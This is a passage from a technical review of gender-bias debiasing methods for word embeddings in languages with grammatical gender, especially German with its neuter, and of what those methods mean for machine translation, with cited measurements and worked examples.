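| Fraction in the formula | 1 | −1 | 1 |

*Es* becomes identical to *er*. If *es* had started at 0.04, it would have become identical to *sie*. At 0.05, it would have equaled the average of the three pronouns, and the formula would have required dividing by zero.

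Subtracting the average keeps a pair of words apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of the gender direction, so without this step the two words would have received the same vector. Two different projections always fall on opposite sides of their average, but three cannot all fall on different sides.

If *er* and *es* had identical vectors in a decoder's output table, they would always get identical scores, so the model could never score *er* higher than *es* without further training.

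A second gender direction solves this, because the formula then places the words on a circle. Suppose the projections on the second direction are −0.1 for *er*, −0.1 for *sie* and 0.5 for *es*. Up to a common factor, the new gender components are (0.94, −0.35), (−0.94, −0.33) and (0.08, 1.00). The three words are distinct, and every neutralized word is equally close to all of them. This may not be desirable, however, because a German word for a doctor ought to be closer to *er* and *sie* than to *es*, which mostly refers to things. The simpler remedy is to leave *es* out and equalize only *er* and *sie*.

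### Methods for more than two classes

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended hard debiasing to race and religion in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. Each of their defining sets contains a word for every class, such as one each for Jews, Christians and Muslims. They subtract each set's average from its word vectors, pool the differences from all sets and keep the first *k* principal components as the bias subspace. Users can choose *k* by checking how much variation each component explains. With sets of three words, *k* = 1 would lead to the same collision as with *er* and *es*.

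Manzini and colleagues tested the method on vectors trained on about 56 million sentences by US users of Reddit. They measured bias as the average cosine distance, 1 − cos(*u*, *v*), between words such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" and words such as "violent" and "liberal". A value of 1 means no association on average. Hard debiasing raised the distance from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion and from 0.892 to 0.925 for race. The F1 score of a part-of-speech tagger fell by about 0.035 after debiasing for religion and by 0.010 after debiasing for gender, but they caution that many of the changes in performance may not be statistically significant. Words with similar biases still clustered together after debiasing, though less so with a larger subspace.

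Grammatical gender is harder to fit into this scheme. Few nouns have masculine, feminine and neuter versions of the same word. Articles do, but the German ones are ambiguous, as a table in Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), *Understanding or Memorizing?*, shows:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |
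| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |

*Der* is masculine in the nominative but feminine in the dative and genitive, and an embedding table has only one vector for all three uses. Masculine and neuter also share *dem* in the dative and *des* in the genitive, so the article distinguishes only two classes in those cases.

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019), Zhou, Shi and colleagues used a method that doesn't need matching words. They collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and applied linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates labelled groups. With three groups, it finds up to two directions. They wrote that their approach can extend to German, but they tested it only on Spanish and French.

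LEACE also needs only labels, and its formula stays the same for three classes. Each noun's label is three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. They always add up to 1, so the third number follows from the other two and LEACE removes at most two directions. *LEACE* reports an experiment in which erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors likewise removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. In the invented example, with equal numbers of nouns in each class, LEACE with three labels would move all three averages to (0, 1/3).

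### What the decoder would lose

A three-class method removes some of the information that a decoder needs. For example, the decoder needs the gender of *Messer* ("knife"), which is neuter, to choose the correct article in *das Messer*.

The number of directions erased, here two out of several hundred, is a poor guide to the damage. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase linear part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. For LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting each token by its frequency alone. Erasing gender from a single embedding table should do much less harm, since part of speech is a more basic category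 and the experiment affected every layer. Editing one layer of BERT at a time had only mild effects until layer 8.

Nor does linear erasure always destroy the choice of gender at the output. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved that a softmax over several classes can sometimes recover information that no linear classifier can read directly. An invented German version of their example uses two professions. Suppose the decoder's internal vector *h* is

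- (1, 1) when the right word is *Arzt* (male doctor),
- (1, −1) for *Ärztin* (female doctor),
- (−1, −1) for *Lehrer* (male teacher),
- (−1, 1) for *Lehrerin* (female teacher).

The masculine average and the feminine average are both (0, 0), so LEACE would remove nothing. But if each word's output vector equals its own *h*, the model chooses correctly every time. For *h* = (1, 1), *Arzt* scores 2, *Ärztin* and *Lehrerin* score 0, and *Lehrer* scores −2. A translation model has tens of thousands of output tokens, so its softmax could easily contain such arrangements. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether erasure just before the output would ruin agreement, leave the bias in place, or do some of both.

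*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves a more general conflict between erasing one attribute and keeping another that is correlated with it. Applied to German, the attribute to keep is the grammatical gender of a job word, and the one to erase is whether the job is stereotypically male or female. Let *m*₁ be the average vector of the masculine forms and *m*₀ that of the feminine forms. Suppose the erasure works perfectly within each form, so that stereotypically male and female jobs have the average *m*₁ among masculine forms and *m*₀ among feminine forms. Over both forms together, the averages for the two kinds of job then differ by

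*β* (*m*₁ − *m*₀),

where *β* is the share of masculine forms among stereotypically male jobs minus their share among stereotypically female jobs. LEACE makes this difference zero. Unless *β* is zero, that requires *m*₁ = *m*₀, which means that the linear difference between masculine and feminine forms is gone. Otherwise some of the stereotype must remain within the masculine forms or within the feminine ones.

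In a word list that contains both forms of every job once, *β* is zero and the conflict disappears. In running text, *β* is positive if women appear more often as nurses than as engineers. The paper's remedy, TC-LEACE, equalizes averages only within each class. For German, it would remove the difference between stereotypically male and female jobs separately among masculine and among feminine forms, without moving *Arzt* and *Ärztin* closer together. The published tests use images. On chest X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. The proof requires only two classes, so the conflict arises in Spanish as well as in German.

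### English "doctor" and German *Ärztin*

An edit that is harmless in the source language can do harm in the target language. Removing the English word "doctor"'s association with men doesn't change its meaning, and a word such as "her" can still indicate the doctor's sex if the edit leaves pronouns unchanged. But neutralizing the German *Ärztin* would remove part of its meaning and make it harder for the decoder to choose between *Ärztin* and *Arzt*.

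A debiasing method therefore needs a different goal on the target side. Zhou and colleagues aim for symmetry. They first estimate a semantic gender direction from pairs such as Spanish *mujer* ("woman") and *hombre* ("man"), and subtract the part that overlaps with the grammatical direction. They then remove the component along the remaining direction from words for things. The two forms of a job title keep this component, but the method shifts both by the same amount so that they are equally far from an anchor point. If *Arzt* had a projection of 0.3 and *Ärztin* one of −0.5 (again, invented numbers), a shift of 0.1 would move them to 0.4 and −0.4, removing the imbalance while keeping *Ärztin* feminine.

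With three genders, the first step would have to subtract two grammatical directions. That is easy to compute, but if the difference between *Mann* and *Frau* lies mostly in the plane those directions span, the subtraction could leave little of it for the later steps to use.

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, divide gender differently, into stereotypes to erase and factual gender to keep. They prove that LEACE can erase stereotypes and leave factual gender intact if the two are independent given the vectors and correlate with the vectors through orthogonal subspaces. They concede that this independence is unlikely in a real model. In practice, their method compares each direction's correlation with stereotypes to its correlation with factual gender and uses a threshold to determine whether to delete it. Even for German and Czech, they represent factual gender with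 pairs such as king and queen and include no neuter class.

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) remove the grammatical gender direction from Spanish and French nouns for things, and also check that masculine and feminine job titles stay distinct. Of the three ways they estimate the direction, the simplest worked best, which was to subtract the average embedding of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns.

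Debiasing the decoder can still help, despite the contrast between source and target. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, LEACE reduced gender errors when applied to the decoder's embedding tables but increased them when applied at the encoder input.

### The case against blaming the neuter

The bias at issue is between men and women, and words for people in three-gender languages are rarely neuter. In the first invented example, deleting one direction merged the masculine and feminine averages. The embeddings still encoded whether a noun is neuter, but that does not indicate a doctor's sex. A two-class method may well be enough for most words for people.

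A more serious difficulty, also found in two-gender languages, is that a direction estimated from pronouns mixes grammar with meaning. German speakers use *er* for men and spoons, and *sie* for women and forks. Italian has the same problem without a neuter, and Gonen and colleagues found that hard debiasing in Italian barely changed how similar inanimate nouns were to one another.

Swedish and Danish, by contrast, have a neuter but only two genders, because, as *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings* (2020) explains, their other gender, uter, does not separate masculine from feminine. Grammatical gender in these languages therefore needs only one axis, and that axis does not distinguish men from women. A language can thus have a neuter without entangling grammatical gender with the difference between men and women, while Italian has that entanglement even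 though it lacks a neuter.

German articles may also be linked because the same form serves several genders and cases. Drechsel and colleagues computed small parameter changes that make language models more likely to swap one article for another, such as *der* for *die*, in one particular gender and case. The changes also affected other genders and cases that use the same article. For each pair of articles, they compared the 1,000 parameters that mattered most to each change. The two most similar changes shared 75 to 90 percent of these parameters, averaged over six models, compared with 39 percent in a control group with no articles in common. The changes in probability were mostly below one percentage point, and the largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that an edit to masculine *der* could also affect feminine *der*, a problem that doesn't depend on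 how many genders German has.

### What each view predicts

If the third gender is the obstacle, debiasing should work less well in German, Russian and Czech than in Spanish, Italian and Hebrew, given models of similar quality. Some of the errors should involve the neuter, for example when a noun for a person wrongly gets the article *das*, or a noun for a thing gets the wrong article after debiasing. A method with three gender classes should also do better than the same method with two.

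If the obstacle is that grammar is entangled with meaning, debiasing methods should already struggle in Spanish and Italian, which have two genders. Adding a third class should help little, and in the decoder it might hurt by deleting more of the grammar. Methods that separate meaning from grammar should bring similar gains in languages with two genders and languages with three.

Neither view predicts a difference between German and Russian, which both have three genders. If a method works in one and fails in the other, the number of genders cannot be the reason. A more likely reason is how often the model splits the words for professions into subwords.

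## Measurements on the word vectors of gendered languages

Grammatical gender strongly affects the word vectors of German, Polish, Italian, Spanish and French. Nouns for things lean toward "he" or "she" according to their grammatical gender, and the available measurements show no stronger effect in German, which has three genders, than in Spanish or Italian, which have two. However, most researchers left out neuter nouns, so their results are better evidence about how grammar and meaning are entangled than about the neuter.

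### Grammar and stereotypes on one scale

A common measure of bias in word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It uses two lists of target words, such as career words and family words, and two lists of attribute words, such as male words *M* and female words *F*. Each target word *w* gets the score

*s*(*w*) = (average of cos(*w*, *m*) over *M*) − (average of cos(*w*, *f*) over *F*),

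which is positive if *w* is closer to the male words. The effect size is the average score of one target list minus the average score of the other, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. For target lists of equal length, it cannot exceed 2.

McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, used WEAT to compare the effects of stereotypes and grammar. They trained word2vec vectors on film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, using the same 5,700 documents in each language. They compared career words with family words to measure stereotypes, and masculine with feminine nouns for objects to measure grammar. They chose objects whose gender differs between German and Spanish. The moon, for example, is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in Spanish (*la luna*), and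 the sun is the reverse. If the moon's association with male or female words came from its meaning, it should be the same in both languages.

Grammatically masculine nouns were closer to male words and feminine nouns to female words, with an effect size of 1.9 in both German and Spanish, almost the maximum. The stereotype effect was 1.6 in English and 1.0 in Dutch. In German it was 0.85, too weak to rule out chance with so few words, and Spanish showed no reliable effect either.

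German and Spanish subtitles may still contain stereotypes. When McCurdy and Serbetçi compared only masculine nouns, the difference between career words and family words disappeared in both languages. Among feminine nouns it was much larger, with an effect size of 1.1 in German. A word list compiled without regard to grammatical gender can therefore exaggerate or hide a stereotype, depending on which nouns it includes. These comparisons used only five nouns for each combination of topic and gender, and the subtitles contained fewer than three million words per language, so the exact effect sizes are not very reliable.

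Dutch, like Swedish and Danish, has a neuter gender but no separate masculine and feminine classes. It showed a reliable stereotype effect, as English did, so having a neuter gender evidently does not by itself prevent WEAT from detecting stereotypes.

McCurdy and Serbetçi then repeated the training on lemmatized text, in which every word is replaced with its base form. The German articles *der*, *die* and *das*, for instance, all become the same word. The association between grammatical gender and male or female words fell below 0.2, and the career–family bias also shrank in English and German. However, the lemmatized English text also replaced "she" with "he", which makes it unsuitable for translation.

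They also give an example from Yandex's translation service, which translated "table" in "the table is hard" as *der Tisch*, the piece of furniture, but in "the table is soft" as the feminine *die Tabelle*, a table of figures. A link between softness and feminine nouns could explain the error, but they concede that the cause is far from certain.

### Same-gender nouns are closer together

Gonen and colleagues measured how grammar affects the distances between nouns. They took 529 pairs of nouns for things from SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs with human similarity ratings that is also available in German and Italian. Their 300-dimensional vectors were trained on Wikipedia.

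Two nouns of the same gender might be close simply because their meanings are similar. To allow for this, Gonen and colleagues split the English pairs in the same way, according to the genders of the German or Italian translations, and used them as a baseline. The table gives the average cosine similarities:

| | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
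| English baseline for Italian | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English baseline for German | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The German gap is larger than the Italian one, but more than half of it also appears in English, where grammatical gender can't be the cause. The excess over English is 0.048 for Italian and 0.033 for German. If a third gender made the grammatical signal stronger, one would expect the German excess to be larger.

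The German pairs include neuter nouns, which is rare in this literature. But Gonen and colleagues counted both masculine–neuter and masculine–feminine pairs as "different gender" and published only the combined average. The figures therefore cannot show whether the vectors of neuter nouns are separate from those of masculine and feminine nouns.

Grammatical gender can give the vector of an ordinary noun as strong a gender association as that of a stereotyped job title. The masculine noun *secolo* ("century") has a projection of 0.073 on the Italian direction from *lei* ("she") to *lui* ("he"), and the feminine noun *zuppa* ("soup") has a projection of −0.079. In comparable English vectors, the projections are 0.06 for "manager" and −0.10 for "nurse".

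Gonen and colleagues applied hard debiasing to the Italian vectors, treating all inanimate nouns as neutral. Every noun's projection on the gender direction became zero, as intended, but the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs fell only from 0.057 to 0.049, which removes 16.67 percent of the excess over English. They reported no German figure. The result is consistent with the clustering that Gonen and Goldberg found in debiased English vectors.

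### Neutralizing the context words

Gender agreement in the surrounding text causes the problem, so Gonen and colleagues tried to remove it before training. Word2vec learns a word's vector by using that word to predict the words nearby, and their version of the software let them change these context words without changing the word itself. *Viaggio* and *gita*, the two Italian nouns for a journey, still get separate vectors, but the same form of "long" now appears beside both.

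Lemmatizing the whole text would be simpler, but it would merge masculine *lungo* and feminine *lunga* into one vocabulary entry. It would also delete number and tense, which carry real information. Gonen and colleagues therefore altered only the context, either by lemmatizing it or by converting all of it to a single gender. The percentages show how much of the excess over English each method closed:

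| Method | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 16.67% | not reported |
| Context changed to masculine, without corrections | 35.42% | 12.12% |
| Context changed to one gender, best result | 91.67% (feminine) | 48.48% (neuter) |
| Context lemmatized | 12.50%, or 68.75% with hand-corrected base forms | 100% |

The best method differed between the languages because their word forms are ambiguous in different ways. In German, many forms fit more than one gender. For example, the program used to analyze the words listed *eine* ("a") as usually feminine but occasionally masculine. When Gonen and colleagues converted the context to masculine, the software left *eine* unchanged because it was already listed as a possible masculine form. *Eine* therefore still appeared next to feminine nouns, and the nouns' vectors still reflected their gender.

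Changing everything to neuter worked better but probably had a similar problem. *Die* and *der* are also plural articles for neuter nouns, as in *die Messer* ("the knives") and *der Messer* ("of the knives"). Software that leaves any possibly neuter word unchanged would therefore leave both unchanged, even though in the singular *die* is feminine and *der* is often masculine. Lemmatizing avoids this problem because all forms of an article share one base form, whichever gender they express. The difficulty comes from the ambiguity of the German articles rather than from the number of genders.

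Italian had the reverse problem because the dictionary behind the Italian software listed different base forms for *dei* and *delle*, the masculine and feminine plural of "of the". Lemmatizing therefore left the gender visible until Gonen and colleagues corrected such entries by hand. Converting words to a single gender worked better. *Delle* has two masculine counterparts, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*. Always choosing *degli* would have made it a new marker of feminine nouns, so they chose whichever form was closest in frequency to the original word. Converting to feminine worked best, probably because some very common articles have fewer competing feminine forms.

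The figure of 100 percent for German refers to average cosine similarity. Gonen and colleagues also measured one word's rank in the other's list of nearest neighbors, and this result was less favorable. For the pairs that people rated most similar, the average rank in German was 5,925 for same-gender pairs and 33,604 for different-gender pairs, in a vocabulary of about 362,000 words. Lemmatizing the context changed these averages to 7,653 and 26,071. This reduced the difference by a third, but it was still more than four times the difference in English. A few very distant pairs can dominate such averages, and for less similar pairs the difference fell below the English one.

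The new vectors did slightly better on general tests. Their correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 rose from 0.280 to 0.288 in Italian and from 0.343 to 0.356 in German, and they also aligned a little better with English vectors. The nearest neighbors of some words changed too. For example, the ten nearest neighbors of German *Welt* ("world", feminine) no longer included the feminine *Erde* ("earth") but now included the neuter *Universum*. Gonen and colleagues consider the new neighbors an improvement, although many readers would have kept *Erde*.

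The method is limited for translation into German because it produces vectors by hiding the gender of articles, which a decoder has to generate. The vectors could initialize a translation model, but the model would presumably relearn the agreement patterns from its German training text.

### Separating semantic from grammatical gender

The method of Zhou and colleagues keeps grammatical gender in the vectors. They estimated one direction, *d*_PCA, from pairs such as "woman" and "man", and a grammatical direction, *d*_g, from masculine and feminine nouns. The grammatical direction predicted the gender of nouns with 92 percent accuracy in Spanish and 83 percent in French.

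The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.389, so they overlapped without being the same. Subtracting the overlap gives the semantic gender direction:

*d*_s = *d*_PCA − (*d*_PCA · *d*_g) *d*_g.

If both original directions have length 1, the remainder has a length of √(1 − 0.389²), or about 0.92, so most of the difference between "man" and "woman" remains after the subtraction. Less might remain in a language such as German, which has a second grammatical direction to subtract.

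In a plot of Spanish words, most nouns for things were near zero on the semantic direction, as they should be. Masculine and feminine job titles were on opposite sides, with the feminine forms farther from zero. When Zhou and colleagues aligned the Spanish vectors with English ones in a shared space, *abogado* ("male lawyer") was closer to "lawyer" than *abogada* ("female lawyer") was. Hard debiasing of the English words did not fix this imbalance, because part of it lies in the Spanish vectors.

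They tested three remedies:

- Shifting is the step, described earlier, that makes the two forms of each job title equally far from an anchor point. The anchor is either zero or the English word.
- Debiasing before alignment applies hard debiasing to the English vectors and then aligns the Spanish or French vectors with them. *Enfermero* and *enfermera* both correspond to "nurse", so a more neutral "nurse" should pull them into more symmetrical positions.
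- The hybrid method debiases English, aligns the languages and then shifts the job titles.

One of their measures adapts WEAT. It sums the scores *s*(*w*) separately for the masculine and feminine job titles, then compares the absolute values of the two sums. A difference of zero means that the masculine forms are as strongly male as the feminine forms are female.

Another measure is a small translation task based on analogies. Given "good", "doctor" and the feminine Spanish adjective *buena*, the program computes *doctor* − *good* + *buena* and ranks all Spanish words by their similarity to the result. *Doctora* should come first. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so it is 1 if the correct word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Zhou and colleagues combined seven adjectives with 58 Spanish and 23 French job titles. This table compares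 the original vectors with those from the hybrid method, using zero as the anchor:

| | Spanish, before | Spanish, after | French, before | French, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in association strength | 3.69 | 0.31 | 2.34 | 0.24 |
| Analogy score, masculine forms | 0.694 | 0.640 | 0.655 | 0.639 |
| Analogy score, feminine forms | 0.207 | 0.345 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
| Gap in analogy scores | 0.487 | 0.295 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
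| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The large drop in the first row is close to guaranteed, since the method moves the words to make them symmetrical, which is the property being measured. On the analogy task, which is more informative, the hybrid method closed about 40 percent of the gap in Spanish and a third of it in French, mostly by improving the feminine forms, though the masculine forms became slightly worse.

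The symmetry measure is a poor guide to translation, even of single words. When the two remedies were applied separately, the one that made the associations more symmetric helped less. In Spanish, shifting alone cut the difference in association strength from 3.69 to 0.31 but closed only about 12 percent of the analogy gap. Debiasing before alignment reduced the difference only to 3.57 but closed about 21 percent of the gap. French showed the same pattern.

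Zhou and colleagues caution that their approach may not remove all the bias. They could not run Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test because masculine and feminine words in Spanish and French cluster for grammatical reasons too.

### German and Polish without their neuter nouns

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, extended this work to German and Polish, which have three genders, and also studied French, Italian and Spanish. In each language, they used a classifier to find the grammatical gender signal in trained vectors and then reduced that signal.

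The strength of the signal was measured as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The effect size fell by an average of 1.3 for French, German and Italian, and 0.56 for Polish and Spanish. Over 90 percent of 10,000 nouns for things became less strongly associated with their grammatical gender, and WEAT results across languages agreed more closely with surveys of implicit bias in the countries where they are spoken.

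The number of genders does not explain this pattern. German did as well as French and Italian, while Polish was grouped with Spanish. A smaller reduction may reflect a weaker initial signal rather than a failure of the method.

The study also cannot show whether two classes are enough for a three-gender language. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trained their classifier only on masculine and feminine nouns, so for German and Polish they removed a masculine–feminine contrast and did not establish what happened to neuter nouns such as *das Messer*.

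### Vectors that depend on the sentence

The measurements so far use static embeddings, with one vector per word. Xiao and Li tested whether one can also separate grammatical from semantic gender in models like BERT, where a word's vector changes with the sentence. They used a Spanish model (BETO), a French one (CamemBERT) and two multilingual ones (mBERT and XLM-R), for six combinations of language and model.

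They collected about 6,000 nouns for things in each language and placed each noun in ten short template sentences, such as one saying that a text mentions it. They used templates because they thought natural sentences would bring in unrelated associations, but they also took sentences from Wikipedia for comparison. Spanish writers often describe the moon (*luna*, feminine) as soft and emotional and the sun (*sol*, masculine) as strong, so a direction estimated from natural sentences would reflect stereotypes as well as grammar.

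After removing the estimated grammatical direction from the vectors, they calculated two scores:

- noun reduction = 1 − (gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things after the edit) / (gap before),
- occupation preservation = (gap between masculine and feminine job titles after the edit) / (gap before).

Both should be close to 1. This makes sense only if the gaps are measured along a semantic gender direction, but one passage of the paper describes projecting the edited vectors onto the direction just deleted, where every gap would be zero.

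The three ways of estimating the direction gave these averages:

| Estimator | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between masculine and feminine averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Linear discriminant analysis, the method Zhou and colleagues used for static vectors, removed less than half of the gap between nouns for things. Xiao and Li suggest that averaging cancels out the noise in individual words, while this noise more easily distorts the results of methods that look for the best boundary.

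Xiao and Li's results only partly support their conclusion that template sentences are best. With the simple difference of averages and no weighting, templates gave better noun reduction than Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations. On the harmonic mean, Xiao and Li's main criterion, templates scored higher in only three. For XLM-R in Spanish, for instance, the harmonic mean was 0.888 with templates and 0.901 with Wikipedia. Giving less weight to nouns with strong semantic associations slightly reduced the harmonic mean in most cases.

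In the template condition, noun reduction was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every model, but occupation preservation varied more, from 0.76 for XLM-R in French to 0.92 for BETO in Spanish. In the worst case, removing grammatical gender also removed about a quarter of the gap between words such as *acteur* and *actrice*, a gap that a translator needs. The scores do not separate stereotypes from the fact that an *actrice* is a woman, so it is unclear how much of the loss would do harm.

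Xiao and Li did not test a three-gender language or one with common and neuter nouns, and they warn that the single direction they found may reflect the masculine–feminine systems that Spanish and French share. They also looked only at the models' final layers and did not train the models for any task. An edit that works in those layers may not work in an embedding table, where a word's vector does not yet depend on the rest of the sentence.

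### Measurements and behavior

These results would matter more to translation if reducing bias in the vectors reliably reduced bias in the software that uses them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by training hundreds of models on vectors with different amounts of bias. They made some vectors less biased and others more biased. One technique removed selected sentences from the training text, such as those that paired "she" with "housekeeper". Another adjusted the finished vectors, pushing some word pairs apart and pulling others together.

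Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. Because these methods leave most of a word's neighbors in place, they expected them to improve the WEAT score without changing how a system behaves. Their experiment was therefore more likely to find a link between measurement and behavior than one using these usual methods.

The systems either worked out whom an English pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues defined bias as a difference in precision or recall between groups, such as sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs, and checked whether it rose and fell with the WEAT effect size.

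No correlation held in every case. The clearest correlation was in the pronoun task, where it was moderate and positive for word2vec vectors but absent for fastText vectors. FastText builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, so other words that share some of those sequences can undo or distort an edit to that word. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that models based on subwords will be harder to predict for the same reason, and translation models are based on subwords. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive with one debiasing technique and negative with the other.

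Spanish showed no positive correlation for gender bias, and in one setting a moderate negative one. Some of this may be noise, since the Spanish experiments had fewer data points. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also had to rebuild the Spanish version of WEAT, because an earlier team had translated the English lists literally and nearly all the nouns for science and art came out feminine, among them *ciencia* ("science") and *novela* ("novel"). They balanced the lists, often by using adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*. A German or Russian version would need balancing across three genders.

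Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics being compared had often measured different biases. For example, one WEAT list tests whether mathematics is associated with male words and the arts with female words, whereas the pronoun task concerns jobs. A weak correlation between them might only reflect this difference in topic. Katô and Miyao therefore took the WEAT words from the extrinsic task's test data, so that for the pronoun task both metrics used the same stereotypically male and female jobs.

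With better-matched words, bias in the vectors had moderate to high correlations with some measures of task bias and little or none with others. So the word lists caused part of the earlier null result, but matching the words did not make the vectors a dependable guide to task bias. The retest covered only English and included no translation task.

Evidence from large language models is similarly mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applied the same metric before and after adapting the models, and found that gender biases about occupations kept their direction. But for surnames and social class, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found no reliable link between eight models' associations and their decisions.

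Gender bias measured in word vectors can run in the opposite direction from bias measured in translations. In *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025), most of the words tested were closer to "she" than to "he" in fastText vectors, but Google Translate often gave them masculine forms in Italian. The vectors and the translator were separate systems, so this comparison does not test debiasing. However, a developer who looked only at the vectors would have tried to correct a female lean when the translations had a masculine default.

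## Vector spaces and translation models shared by several languages

Most debiasing tools and word lists exist only for English, so it would be convenient to debias English once and carry the result over to German or Russian. This requires linking the languages, either by training word vectors for each language separately and then aligning them, or by training one model on several languages at once. Attempts to carry debiasing across languages have mostly used aligned vectors. The main study of multilingual translation models measured their gender bias but did not debias their vectors.

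### Rotating separate spaces into one

Two separately trained sets of word vectors have no common coordinates, so the third entry of the vector for German *Hund* is unrelated to the third entry of the vector for English "dog". But *Hund* is close to *Katze* much as "dog" is close to "cat", so rotating the whole German space can roughly align it with the English one.

Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, used a standard way of finding the right turn. It starts from a list of translation pairs, here based on the 5,000 most frequent English words. If *x*ᵢ is the German vector and *y*ᵢ the English vector of pair *i*, the task is to find the matrix *W* that minimizes

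Σᵢ ‖*W x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖²,

where *W* must be orthogonal, which permits rotations and reflections but no stretching. Mathematicians call this the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If *UΣV*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ, then *W* = *UV*ᵀ. Multiplying every German vector by *W* moves the whole German vocabulary into the English space, including words that were not on the list.

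An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so *Arzt* is as close to *er* after the rotation as before. A strict rotation therefore cannot add or remove bias within German. It only makes German words comparable with English ones, so that a correction learned in English can apply to both.

### The inBias measure

Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, studied how the choice of target space affects bias. (Jieyu Zhao was also the first author of the GN-GloVe paper.) They collected 257 pairs of occupation words and ten pairs of gendered seed words, such as "he" and "she", in English, Spanish, German and French. Their measure, inBias, is

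inBias = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |dis(*M*ᵢ, *S*_M) − dis(*F*ᵢ, *S*_F)|.

*M*ᵢ and *F*ᵢ are the masculine and feminine forms of occupation *i*, *S*_M and *S*_F are the male and female seed words, and dis(*w*, *S*) is the average of 1 − cos(*w*, *s*) over the seed words *s* in *S*. If *Arzt* had an average distance of 0.55 from the male words and *Ärztin* had an average distance of 0.66 from the female words, the pair would contribute 0.11, close to the actual German average. A score of zero means that every masculine form is as close to the male words as its feminine partner is to the female words.

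An occupation with only one form goes into both lists. inBias therefore measures whether English "doctor" leans toward men or women, whereas for German *Arzt* and *Ärztin* it measures whether the two forms are symmetrical. Zhao and colleagues concluded that German and French are more biased than English and Spanish, but the English scores measure something slightly different from the scores in the other three languages.

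inBias compares paired job titles, partly to avoid having to compile a list of neutral words for each language. It uses only masculine and feminine forms, although German has a third gender, so its scores don't measure how alignment affects German neuter nouns.

### How the target space changes the scores

The first column of figures shows each language's inBias score before alignment, and the other columns show its score after alignment to another space. "Debiased English" means English vectors after hard debiasing.

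| Vectors | Alone | To English | To debiased English | To Spanish | To German | To French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0830 | – | – | 0.0639 | 0.0699 | 0.0628 |
| Debiased English | 0.0501 | – | – | 0.0458 | 0.0524 | 0.0441 |
| Spanish | 0.0803 | 0.0889 | 0.0665 | – | 0.0634 | 0.0642 |
| German | 0.1079 | 0.1124 | 0.0876 | 0.0716 | – | 0.0805 |
| French | 0.0940 | 0.1027 | 0.0905 | 0.0768 | 0.0782 | – |

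German's score rose from 0.1079 to 0.1124 in the English space, but this change was not statistically significant, and neither were the changes for French in the two English spaces. German's score fell by 19 percent in the debiased English space and by 34 percent in the Spanish one, while the largest reductions for Spanish and French were 21 and 18 percent. German was also about as good a target as French for the Spanish vectors. None of these results suggests that a third gender hinders debiasing, though German is the only three-gender language in the comparison.

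Zhao and colleagues aligned the embeddings with RCSLS, which is optimized to make each word's translation its nearest neighbor and does not require a strict rotation. A strict rotation would have left every score unchanged, so the changes in inBias must come from stretching or squeezing the space.

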